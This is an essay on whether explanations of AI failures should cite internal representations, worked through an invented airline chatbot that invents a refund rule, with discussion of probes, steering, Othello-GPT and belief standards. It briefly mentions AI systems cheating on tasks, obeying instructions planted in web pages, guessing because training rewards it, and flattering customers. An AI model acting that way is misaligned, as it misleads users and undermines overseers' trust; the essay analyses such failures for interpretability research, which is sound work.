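# Whether explanations of AI failures should refer to internal mental representations

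## What is being explained, and the kinds of explanation on offer

AI failures include stating falsehoods, cheating on tasks, and obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. People explain such failures in two broad ways. A *representational explanation* cites an internal state of the system, together with its *content* (what the state is about), as a cause of the behaviour. A *practice-based explanation* cites observable circumstances such as the prompt and the tools, established ways of acting, and the system's history, and leaves out internal content. Philosophers and psychologists argued over the same choice in explaining human conduct long before language models existed. Language models have changed the argument somewhat, because researchers can read and alter a model's internal states during a computation with far more precision than is possible with a person.

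### One false answer, explained four ways

Take an invented case. A customer asks an airline's chat assistant whether she can get her money back for a ticket. The assistant replies that the airline refunds any ticket cancelled within 30 days of purchase. The airline has no such rule and never had one. Why did the assistant do that? Four engineers might give four answers:

- It believed that the rule existed.
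- No policy document was in its prompt, and questions like hers customarily get an answer.
- Its training rewarded guessing.
- A certain activation pattern was present when it produced the reply.

The belief answer is a representational explanation. It posits a state whose content is that the airline refunds tickets within 30 days, and it uses that content to account for what the assistant wrote. The missing-document and training answers are both practice-based. The missing-document answer mentions only things an outsider could check, namely the text that went into the model and a habit of customer service. The training answer also cites factors outside the model, but earlier ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real explanation of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that the usual training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over admitting uncertainty,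 so models behave like students facing a hard exam. The activation answer names something inside the machine but attributes no content to it, so it is not yet a representational explanation.

The four kinds of explanation can be combined. Training might have produced the belief, and the belief might consist in the activation pattern. Everyday explanations mix such elements freely. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera led the software to take a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, the car went too fast, and a bump in the road threw it off course. The misread limit is an internal representation, the debris is a cause of that representation, and the bump contributed to the crash without affecting the representation. Jacovi and colleagues take no position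 on whether the software really represents anything. They are concerned with how listeners interpret an explanation, and they cite evidence that listeners, including computer-science students, read human-like thought into AI behaviour even when the explanation does not mention any.

### What produced the reply, and what makes it wrong

A failure is a departure from a standard. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), for example, follows an international standard for software terms in defining a failure as the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. Someone has to set those requirements and limits, so an explanation of a failure has two parts, one about what produced the output and one about what makes it wrong.

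One of the two parts can change while the other stays the same. Suppose the airline's board had adopted a 30-day rule that morning and nobody had updated the assistant. Everything inside the assistant would have happened as before, but the reply would have been true. So a complete account of how the reply came about would not establish that it was a failure. The standard can also change while the facts stay the same. If the airline had instructed the assistant to pass every refund question to staff, the reply would have been a failure even with the rule in force. Under a scoring scheme that gives points for confident answers, it might have been a success.

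The belief answer is appealing partly because it seems to supply both parts at once, since a false belief is already a mistake and also leads to false statements. A practice-based explanation has to bring in the standard separately, for instance from the airline's published terms, which is easy in this case. It is unclear whether the belief answer can avoid bringing in a standard separately, because philosophers of language disagree about what fixes a standard of error.

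### Causes as things one could change

All four answers are claims about causes, so it helps to hold them to the same test. The *interventionist account of causation*, which the philosopher James Woodward has done most to develop, provides one: X causes Y if changing X, while holding other things fixed, would change Y. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, uses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings on a storm, so the reading predicts the storm well. But moving the needle by hand, without regard to the air pressure, doesn't change the weather, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

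The change to X must affect Y only through X, and Woodward calls such a change an *intervention*. If an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, they may recover because being treated cheers them up, and the drug would then get credit for a recovery it did not cause.

On this account, an explanation must help answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills do not explain why he did not get pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

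Applied to the airline, the test is simple to run. Let X stand for whether the policy document is in the prompt, and let Y = 1 if the reply invents a rule. Engineers put the same question to the assistant 1,000 times with the document and 1,000 times without it. Say, with invented numbers, that it makes up a rule in 20 runs with the document and in 400 without. The effect of leaving the document out is then

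P(Y = 1 | do(X = absent)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = present)) = 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38,

where "do" marks that the engineers set the value of X themselves and did not merely observe it.

On the interventionist account, an absence can count as a cause, just as a gardener's failure to water a plant counts as a cause of its death. Some philosophers instead require a continuous physical process that carries energy or momentum from cause to effect, and for them a missing document could not cause anything. The interventionist account suits the present dispute better because it does not favour inner causes over outer ones, though it sets a demanding test for both. The belief answer passes only if changing the belief, and nothing else that matters, would change the reply. Adding the policy document does not test that, since the document could alter the reply without acting through any belief. Testing the belief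 answer directly requires intervening inside the model.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) divides the work into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each an ID number; "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns each ID into a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding text. A final stage converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, perhaps "sleeps", adds it to the text and starts again.

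*Activations* are the numbers that the network computes while producing its output. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes them as a running sum. The model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to it, using information from other tokens and the results of further processing at that position. A change to the sum at one layer therefore carries forward to all later layers. When the airline's assistant has written "any ticket cancelled within", the activations determine how probable "30" is as the next token.

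A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off these activations. They collect activations from many texts that have the property and many that lack it, fit the classifier, and test it on new texts. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorising which words occur, so researchers also run control tasks in which they give the words random labels. If the probe learns the random labels equally well, its score on the real property means little. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adds a stricter check, which is to alter the input so that the property changes and see whether the probe's output changes accordingly.

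*Steering* changes a model's activations while it generates text. The usual method takes the average activation over examples with the property, subtracts the average over examples without it, and adds some multiple of the difference to the model's activations. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares this with ordinary prompting, which also works by changing the information the model uses to compute later tokens. In the airline case, adding the policy document would also change the activations, so the explanation that cites the missing document and the one that cites activations may describe two points in the same causal chain.

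A probe yields an observation, and steering is an attempt at an intervention. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Walsh and Barkett studied a human tendency to take different risks after a loss depending on whether the loss is still on paper or has been settled. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a "settled minus paper" direction in the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The direction also separated the two kinds of scenario in new prompts, including some written by a different AI model. It seemed to predict behaviour too, since a reading one standard deviation higher went with a bet 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. But when Walsh and Barkett controlled for the topic of the prompt, the sums involved and a few other features, the difference shrank to 5 francs, which is statistically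 indistinguishable from zero. Features of the prompt play the same role here as air pressure does in the barometer example.

Steering supported this. Pushing the activations towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing them towards "paper" also raised it, by 12 francs, when it should have lowered it if the direction controlled the bet. The median change was zero throughout. This null result is limited evidence, since it comes from one direction at one layer of one small model, and about a quarter of the prompts yielded no usable comparison. The model may well use the information in some form that this direction missed.

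*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which directions steer a model successfully but cannot be decoded with the "logit lens", a method that converts mid-network activations straight into predicted words. Steering is also unreliable. Braun examined it on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's conduct and personality, and reports that its effects vary from one input to the next and sometimes go in the wrong direction.

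### Patterns, representations and beliefs

Suppose the engineers find an activation pattern that accompanies the false refund reply, and removing it makes the reply go away. They have then found a cause of the reply, but it is still an open question whether the pattern is a representation.

Machine-learning researchers often use the word *representation* for any pattern of activations. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept this as engineering shorthand but object to drawing conclusions from it about what a model grasps of reality. In the stricter sense, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also prefer in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be right or wrong about it, and is useful to the system because of what it stands for. Philosophers call the physical pattern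 the *vehicle* and distinguish it from the content. A vehicle can have effects even when its content is unknown. For example, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes copying activation patterns from one model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. This measurably shifted Phi-3's output compared with a control, but the text Phi-3 wrote diverged from the subject of the original.

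Correlation does not establish content either, as cases of error show. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes someone wearing glasses that flip the image. She reaches left for an object on her right, and the natural explanation is that her visual system misrepresents where things are. But her internal states carry just as much information about the scene as those of a person without the glasses. If representing were only a matter of carrying information, there would be no misrepresentation to explain her error. Similarly, a pattern in the assistant that occurs whenever a question resembles the ones other airlines answer with "30 days" is an accurate sign of that resemblance. It counts as a mistake about *this* airline's rules only if there is some reason to say that it is supposed to track those rules.

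A belief is more than a representation. It is a *propositional attitude*, a state such as believing, wanting or intending that something is so. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the whole proposition is known, the system could hold it as a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. Similarly, the assistant could represent *refunds within 30 days* because it treats this as true, which would fit the belief answer, or because it is considering what the customer hopes to hear, which would not.

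Having representations also seems to require less than having a mind. Chalmers holds that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. He suggests a broader category of "generalized propositional attitudes" so that researchers can study such states without first deciding whether the system has a mind. One can therefore accept that the assistant represents a refund rule without saying that it believes in one, since philosophers have proposed further conditions for belief.

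### Must, may, and when it helps

Disputes about the refund case, and about real ones, tend to run three questions together.

*Must an explanation of a failure posit representations?* Answering yes means holding that even a complete account of prompts, practices and training history would not adequately explain some failures.

*May an explanation posit them?* This depends on whether it makes sense to attribute content to a model's internal states at all. A firm no would also settle the other two questions, but a yes would leave both open, because a legitimate explanation can still be unnecessary or useless.

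Whether it helps to posit internal mental representations depends on the failure being explained and on what the people asking want to do about it.

People often treat evidence on one question as evidence on another. If the airline adds its policy to the prompt and the false replies stop, the engineers did not need to refer to the assistant's beliefs to fix the problem. That does not show that talk of its beliefs was confused. Similarly, if a probe and a steering experiment both succeed, they support the claim that the model has a state worth calling a representation, but they do not show that an explanation of the reply has to mention it.

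If the airline's assistant kept promising 30 days even with the correct policy in its prompt, the missing document could no longer explain the error. A hypothesis about what the assistant represents would then be useful, because it predicts more than that one reply. An assistant that represents a 30-day rule should turn down a customer who cancels on day 31 and accept one who cancels on day 29, and it should do the same when the question is in Spanish. Saying only that a certain activation pattern was present predicts none of this.

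## How an explanation by internal representation works

An engineer who explains the refund reply by saying the assistant represents a 30-day rule has to show four things: that the model contains an identifiable state, that this state stands for the rule, that the model uses the state when it composes the reply, and that changing the state would change the reply in the way one would expect from what the state represents. Researchers have gathered evidence for all four in a much simpler system, a small language model that plays the board game Othello.

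### From a candidate state to an explanation

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this model, Othello-GPT, on millions of game transcripts, each a list of moves such as F5 D6 C3, without the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, the model continued a game with a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. Does it keep track of the board to do this?

The search for a candidate state starts with probes. Li's team trained probes to read off from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and their error rate was only 1.7 per cent, as Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report. So the activations carry information about the board. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this precise with a standard measure, mutual information. For an internal state R and a feature z of the board, it is

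I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z, measured in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Suppose that a square is occupied in half of all positions, so that H(z) is 1 bit, and that a certain pattern gives the right answer nine times in ten. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.47 bits, and the pattern carries about 0.53 bits of information about the square. A pattern unrelated to the square would carry none.

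Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink that the printer had in stock, so something else must determine which of these the map represents. According to Chalmers, most philosophical theories of content rely on two principles, one based on a state's causes and the other on its effects. The first works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas such as addition, while the second often fails to single out one content, so theorists increasingly combine them.

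Researchers narrow down a representation's content by experiment. Researchers at Anthropic found an activation pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes two checks on it. The pattern responded to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to photographs of it. A pattern for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have done so too, so the researchers also checked that only this bridge produced the strongest responses. In the Othello case, the first guess about content was slightly off. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple linear probe could read the board well if they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

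The model must also use the information that the internal state carries. Someone who mops up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not its information about the streets. A probe can also extract information that the model can't use. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt: if you are stuck on a clue, it doesn't help you that a cleverer person could solve it. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes, reasoning that the model can use what a simple probe can extract, just as an adult can follow clues that a child can.

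The last step is to intervene. Nanda's team added a vector to the activations that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predictions shifted to moves that fitted the altered board. A mere change in the predictions would have been much weaker evidence, because researchers can use the proposed content to predict which change to expect. If the intervention produces some other change, that counts against the proposed content. For example, if disabling a supposed grammar pattern left the model's grammar intact but made it confuse dogs with horses, the pattern would affect the model's behaviour, but not by representing grammar. A null result is harder to interpret, because a state may contribute to the behaviour even though another state is enough to produce it alone.

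For the airline, the engineers would look for a pattern that distinguishes runs in which the assistant applies a 30-day rule from runs in which it applies a 14-day rule or none. They would check that the pattern is inactive when a customer mentions a 30-day free trial. Then they would replace the 30-day pattern with the 14-day one and ask about a ticket cancelled on day 20. If the pattern represents the rule, the assistant should now refuse the refund. If the assistant writes "14" where it would have written "30" but still grants the refund, the pattern represents the number rather than the rule.

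### Four conditions for a belief-like state

A state that passes all these steps might still be a supposition, or a guess about what the customer wants to hear. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating a state as a belief. They have in mind an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write.

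They look inside the model because the usual way of measuring belief requires a subject with something to gain. Ask a person how probable rain is, and promise to pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it does not, where x is the probability she announces. If she privately thinks the probability is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²].

The slope of this expression in x is 2(p − x), so the payment is highest when x = p, and she earns the most by being honest. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered the behaviour of language models too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That reason is somewhat weaker now that models work as agents and leave long records of choices.

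*Accuracy* requires the tag to be mostly right on matters where the model should know the answer. Even an explanation of a false reply needs this condition. If the tag marked as many falsehoods as truths on settled questions, such as whether Paris is in France, we would have no grounds for calling it a tag for truth, and we could learn nothing from how it marked the refund rule. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the condition to the philosopher Donald Davidson's *principle of charity*, which says that someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, would explain why the model does so well.

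The tag's accuracy doesn't show that it marks truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. The tag might mark what is easy to verify online, or what most Westerners accept. In the airline's case, it might mark what airlines usually promise. If other airlines do usually refund within 30 days, the tag would be correct, and the explanation could not cite a false belief.

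*Coherence* requires the tag's verdicts to be consistent with each other. If it marks "tickets are refundable for 30 days" as true, it should mark the negation as false, give the same verdict on a paraphrase, and also mark "a ticket cancelled on day 10 is refundable" as true. Engineers can test this without knowing the facts. The tag should also work on compound sentences, so it should mark "the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even" as true, even though nobody has counted them. Testing for coherence has caught real mistakes. Some early truth probes stopped working when researchers added the word "not" to sentences. But coherence doesn't single out belief either, because a tag that tracks what the typical airline's website says about refunds may also be coherent.

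*Uniformity* requires the tag to be read the same way across subjects. If the direction that meant "true" for refunds meant "false" for baggage, the engineers would have to calibrate the tag separately for each topic. They cannot calibrate it on refunds, because they are still trying to find out what the assistant takes to be true about refunds. They have to calibrate it on capitals and baggage allowances, then apply the same reading to refunds.

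Uniformity is also the condition most open to objection, since a model would presumably still have beliefs even if engineers lacked a convenient way to read them. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that the condition is pragmatic. They write that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Better tools could also reveal uniformity that today's probes miss.

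*Use* requires the model to rely on the tag as a person relies on a belief. In one imagined test, the model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should pick the newspaper. In another, a customer wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. Pushing the tag for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false should make the model recommend the more expensive one.

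A belief is hard to identify by its effects because they depend on the system's other states. An honest witness and a liar both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things. If engineers push the refund rule towards false, an assistant whose other states favour informing the customer should stop promising the refund. An assistant trained mainly to please might promise it however the rule was tagged, and the engineers could then wrongly conclude that the assistant had no belief about the rule.

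All four conditions come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that if no state met them, describing language models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and report strong accuracy and use in large models, moderate coherence, and uniformity when the training data were diverse. Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that meeting the conditions may still not be enough for belief, because probes are too coarse to distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes.

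### Ramsey's test: more than a cause

The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that researchers had come to call almost anything between a network's input and its output a representation. In a passage that Yetman quotes, he warned that the representational theory of mind was turning into a theory of whatever is causally relevant to the processing, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook". His complaint suggests testing an explanation by replacing, for example, "represents the 30-day rule" with "causes the reply" and checking whether anything is lost.

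A state can have content and cause an effect without the content contributing to that effect. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, retells an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A soprano sings a word that means love, and a glass shatters. The word's meaning played no part in breaking the glass, because any other word at that pitch would have broken it, and the same word sung lower would not have.

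Dretske uses a thermostat to show when meaning helps explain behaviour. A metal strip bends in the cold and closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. Dretske calls the bending a *triggering cause*. It turns on the boiler because an engineer wired the strip in, and the engineer did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. Dretske calls the engineer's reason a *structuring cause*, and content belongs to this second kind of cause. In an animal, learning can take the engineer's place. Suppose some brain state reliably occurs when there is ripe fruit overhead. Reaching up at such moments gets the animal food, so over time the state comes to trigger reaching because of what it indicates. Grzankowski suggests that training could do the same for a language model.

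This gives content a role in the history of how the state came to influence replies. An explanation that cites training already refers to that history, and may do so without mentioning content. The representational explanation adds that training gave the state this influence *because* the state carried information about refund rules. That could be false even if the state does cause the reply.

Yetman gives content a different role, which is to unify behaviour that would otherwise need many separate explanations. In an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each route, but the explanation that the squirrel represents the feeder's location covers them all.

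Some inner causes of the refund reply would fail Ramsey's test. If a pattern only makes the token "30" more probable, calling it a cause is a complete description of its role. But if the same pattern also determines what the assistant tells customers who cancel on day 29 or day 31, an explanation that left out what it represents would be reduced to a list of unrelated effects.

An internal representation can also explain some of a model's behaviour but not all of it. Late in a game of Othello, nearly every empty square is a legal move. Nanda's team found that at this stage the model often computes its move before it computes the state of the board. The representation of the board explains the model's opening moves but may play no part in many of its late ones.

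### One false content, many mistakes

The case for these explanations is perhaps clearest for errors. Someone who wrongly believes that a meeting starts at three will book the wrong train, tell a colleague the wrong time and arrive late. That one false belief explains all three errors and lets us predict others. Chalmers applies the same reasoning to language models. Giving the same wrong answer however the question is worded suggests that a model has a false belief, while a model whose answer changes with the wording probably has no settled belief.

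One experiment shows both the promise of explaining outputs by internal representation and how such an explanation can go wrong. Kevin Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that seemed crucial when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if a single false content produced both outputs. But other researchers found that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead the model to name the Eiffel Tower, as it should have if the model had represented that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Whatever Meng and colleagues changed was tied to the wording and direction of the question. I think this counts in favour of the method, since it can show that a proposed content is wrong.

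Related mistakes can also have a common cause outside the model. If the training text included hundreds of airline pages with a 30-day rule and worked examples, those pages could have produced each of the assistant's errors separately. Both explanations predict a cluster of errors, and only an intervention can distinguish them. If the errors all depend on one internal state, changing that state should correct all of them together, including errors on questions nobody had asked before.

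A system can make systematic errors even when its representations are accurate. Yetman imagines someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round and gets lost every time. An assistant could likewise represent the airline's policy correctly and still wrongly promise refunds, because later processing turns the correct information into a pleasing reply. Engineers who inferred from the false replies that the assistant had a false belief would then try to correct a representation that was already accurate.

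The explanation would also be circular if the engineers inferred the content from the assistant's mistakes and then used it to explain those same mistakes. They can avoid this by using one set of questions to determine the content and then predicting the answers to another set. But this doesn't give them the standard that makes the state mistaken. Beckmann and Queloz describe two proposals. On the first, a state can be mistaken as long as outsiders can assess it as right or wrong, but then the standard comes from the airline's published terms, as it would in a practice-based explanation. On the second, training gives a state the function of representing something, and the state is in error when it occurs without that thing. The engineers would then have to show that training gave the state the function of tracking this airline's rules rather than the rules of airlines in general.

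### Block's look-up table

Two systems can behave alike but work in entirely different ways. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this in 1981 with an imaginary machine, which Grzankowski describes. Block assumes that there are only finitely many sensible conversations of a limited length. A programmer stores them all, and the machine talks by looking up the conversation so far and printing the next line. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, although all the intelligence would be the programmer's.

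Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. With 1,000 sensible sentences to choose from at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could go 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it is, then good conversation does not by itself show what kind of process produced it.

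Grzankowski uses this to criticize a well-known study in which Microsoft researchers credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence. They gave it tasks modelled on psychological tests and judged its answers without examining its internal workings. Grzankowski argues that such tests work for children because we already know that a child's brain resembles an adult's. We have no such knowledge about a language model, so the same performance supports a weaker conclusion.

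Grzankowski also gives a real example, the language model GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and that John then gave some milk to someone not yet named, the model supplies "Mary", as a competent speaker would. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it does this. Some components of the network detect which name occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one. The output alone would not have revealed that nothing in this process involves giving, or the fact that people rarely give things to themselves.

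Block's argument shows that the same behaviour can come from different inner processes, but it does not show that any language model contains representations. Examining a model's internals may reveal a shallow process, as it did here. The argument also does not rule out explanations based on training. Block's machine and a trained model have very different histories, and one can cite those histories without attributing content to either.

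Behaviour can also rule out more than Block's example suggests. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 12, so researchers can test for look-up by asking about cases the system has not encountered in training. After Li's team retrained Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary games. Yetman also cites an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and names and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. When Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour names, so that every pair was new but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36 per cent. With randomly shuffled pairs, it was 13 per cent.

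Yetman seems too quick to conclude that representation is the only serious alternative left once look-up fails. The procedure that GPT-2 Small uses to pick "Mary" works for new names, so it is not a stored list of sentences, but it also involves no representation of who gave what to whom. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models combine memorised fragments, shallow rules and deeper mechanisms, sometimes for the same task. The airline's engineers would have to find out which of these produced the refund reply.

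Williams and colleagues object to the contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. Researchers learn from behaviour what needs explaining, and the pattern of a system's failures often suggests how it works. For example, a horse called Clever Hans, whom Grzankowski also discusses, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators varied who asked the questions and whether the questioner knew the answer, and found, without having to examine his brain, that he was reading cues from people around him.

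### Whether the algorithm would be enough

Someone with complete knowledge of the model's computations could in principle predict every word of the refund reply without mentioning refunds, rules or beliefs. Chalmers gives three reasons to include content in the explanation anyway. A full account of the computation would be too complicated for people to follow. It would predict the action without explaining why the system performed it. It would also miss generalisations, because many different computations can share a feature that we see only by describing what they are about.

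The argument from complexity depends on human limits, so better software for summarising computations might weaken it. The argument from generalisations is stronger because it holds even for an observer who could follow every step. Such an observer could predict the model's replies in English and Spanish and still overlook that both follow the same rule. Identifying that shared rule is the benefit Ramsey's test is meant to detect, and it depends on the generalisation being real. If the model handled the two languages separately, there would be no shared rule for the computational account to leave out.

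The remaining reason depends on what one means by "why". Grzankowski gives the example of Sam, who is waving a book around the office. A neuroscientist could explain this by citing the state of Sam's brain. A philosopher could say that Sam wants to swat a fly and believes that a book will work. Both explanations can be true, but only the philosopher's makes sense of what Sam is doing. Yet one could also say that there is a fly in the room and that people commonly swat flies with whatever is at hand. That also explains why Sam is waving the book, without mentioning Sam's brain or beliefs.

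Chalmers has a good reply to someone who thinks computational facts are all we need, but not yet to someone who prefers to cite circumstances and customs, because those explanations are also easy to follow, give reasons and cover many cases. He does not claim otherwise. He calls himself an explanatory pluralist and accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better. His argument supports the view that explanations may cite content, and that doing so often helps, but it does not show that they must.

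His own proposal is *propositional interpretability*, the study of AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Its long-term goal is a "thought logger", a program that would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. In the airline case, a log would show whether the assistant had judged that the rule existed or had only adopted the goal of satisfying the customer. No current method comes close to producing such a log. Most probes, for example, can test only for propositions that researchers have chosen in advance.

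### How much the explanation claims

People who say that the assistant represents a 30-day rule may mean quite different things. The most demanding view is *realism*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended for human minds. On this view, beliefs are real inner states that have content, cause behaviour and interact in ways that mirror ordinary reasoning. Whether the assistant has such a state does not depend on whether anyone finds it useful to say so.

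Goldstein and Levinstein defend realism about representations in language models by arguing that the models meet five conditions taken from rival theories. The conditions require internal states to carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Drawing on several theories is sensible when philosophers disagree about which is right. But some of the evidence for different conditions comes from different systems, so it does not show that any one state meets all five. For example, Othello-GPT supports the condition about information, while studies of colour and direction words support the one about structure. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief, which they think also requires stable dispositions to act. They find the behaviour of language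 models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Realism about internal representations would be hard to defend if interventions on the supposed states kept failing, or if nothing about a system could determine what its states represent.

The philosopher Frances Egan makes a weaker claim. She holds that the real theory of a cognitive system specifies the mathematical function it computes, and that content is a *gloss* connecting this computation to what we wanted to understand. In David Marr's theory of vision, for instance, an early stage of processing computes how sharply light intensity changes across the image. We say that it detects edges because, in our world, such changes usually come from the edges of objects. In a world where they came from something else, we would describe the same computation differently. Applied to the airline, "the assistant represents a 30-day rule" would be a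 helpful way to relate the assistant's computations to refunds, but it would not state an additional fact about the machinery. An argument that nothing inside the model fixes a unique content would therefore do little to undermine Egan's view. Evidence that the gloss misleads engineers about what the system will do would be a stronger objection.

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. We can predict a chess computer, for example, by treating it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs, and it need not have a separate inner state for each one. Even if a search for a refund state failed, the assistant would still count as believing in a 30-day rule, provided that it went on behaving as if there were one. Block's machine is the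 harder case for Dennett, since it would behave exactly like a believer. The stance also does not identify an inner cause that engineers could change, which a representational explanation is supposed to do.

Chalmers's generalised attitudes do not require a mind, so they avoid a different set of objections. In the abstract of a more recent talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Someone who denies that the assistant is conscious or understands anything can still accept that it has a quasi-belief about refunds. But a quasi-belief also has to be about something, so the objections that the content is indeterminate or explains nothing apply to it too. Quasi-beliefs are enough for engineers who want to stop the false replies. They are not enough for a customer who wants to know whether the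 assistant lied to her, because, as Grzankowski argues, only a system with the right kind of cognitive activity can lie.

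## Arguments from the philosophy of language against inner representations

Someone who says that an assistant represents a 30-day rule assumes that an inner item can guide what a system does, and that something determines which rule the item stands for. Twentieth-century philosophers attacked both assumptions in writing about human minds. Gilbert Ryle denied that intelligent behavior has to be guided by inner rules. Ludwig Wittgenstein, and later Saul Kripke in a book about him, doubted that anything inside a person determines which rule she is following. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings.

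### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacks what he calls the "intellectualist legend". According to the legend, to do something intelligently is to do two things: consider a rule, then carry it out. A chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before cooking, and a chess player would have to run through the relevant tactical maxims before moving. Ryle objects that witty people cannot state the rules by which they make jokes, and that people reasoned well before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. A defender of the legend could answer that the consulting happens too fast to notice. Ryle's main argument applies even then:

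1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable rule, and this inner act guides the outer one.
2. Considering a rule is also an act, which an agent can perform intelligently or stupidly.
3. Considering a rule stupidly would not make the outer act intelligent.
4. So the agent must first consider how to consider the rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of inner acts, yet people do act intelligently. The legend is therefore false.

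The regress arises both when an agent picks a rule and when she applies it. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning should think of a moral principle, not a recipe, and picking the right one already takes good sense. Applying a rule takes good sense too, since a soldier who accepts everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy can still be a bad general.

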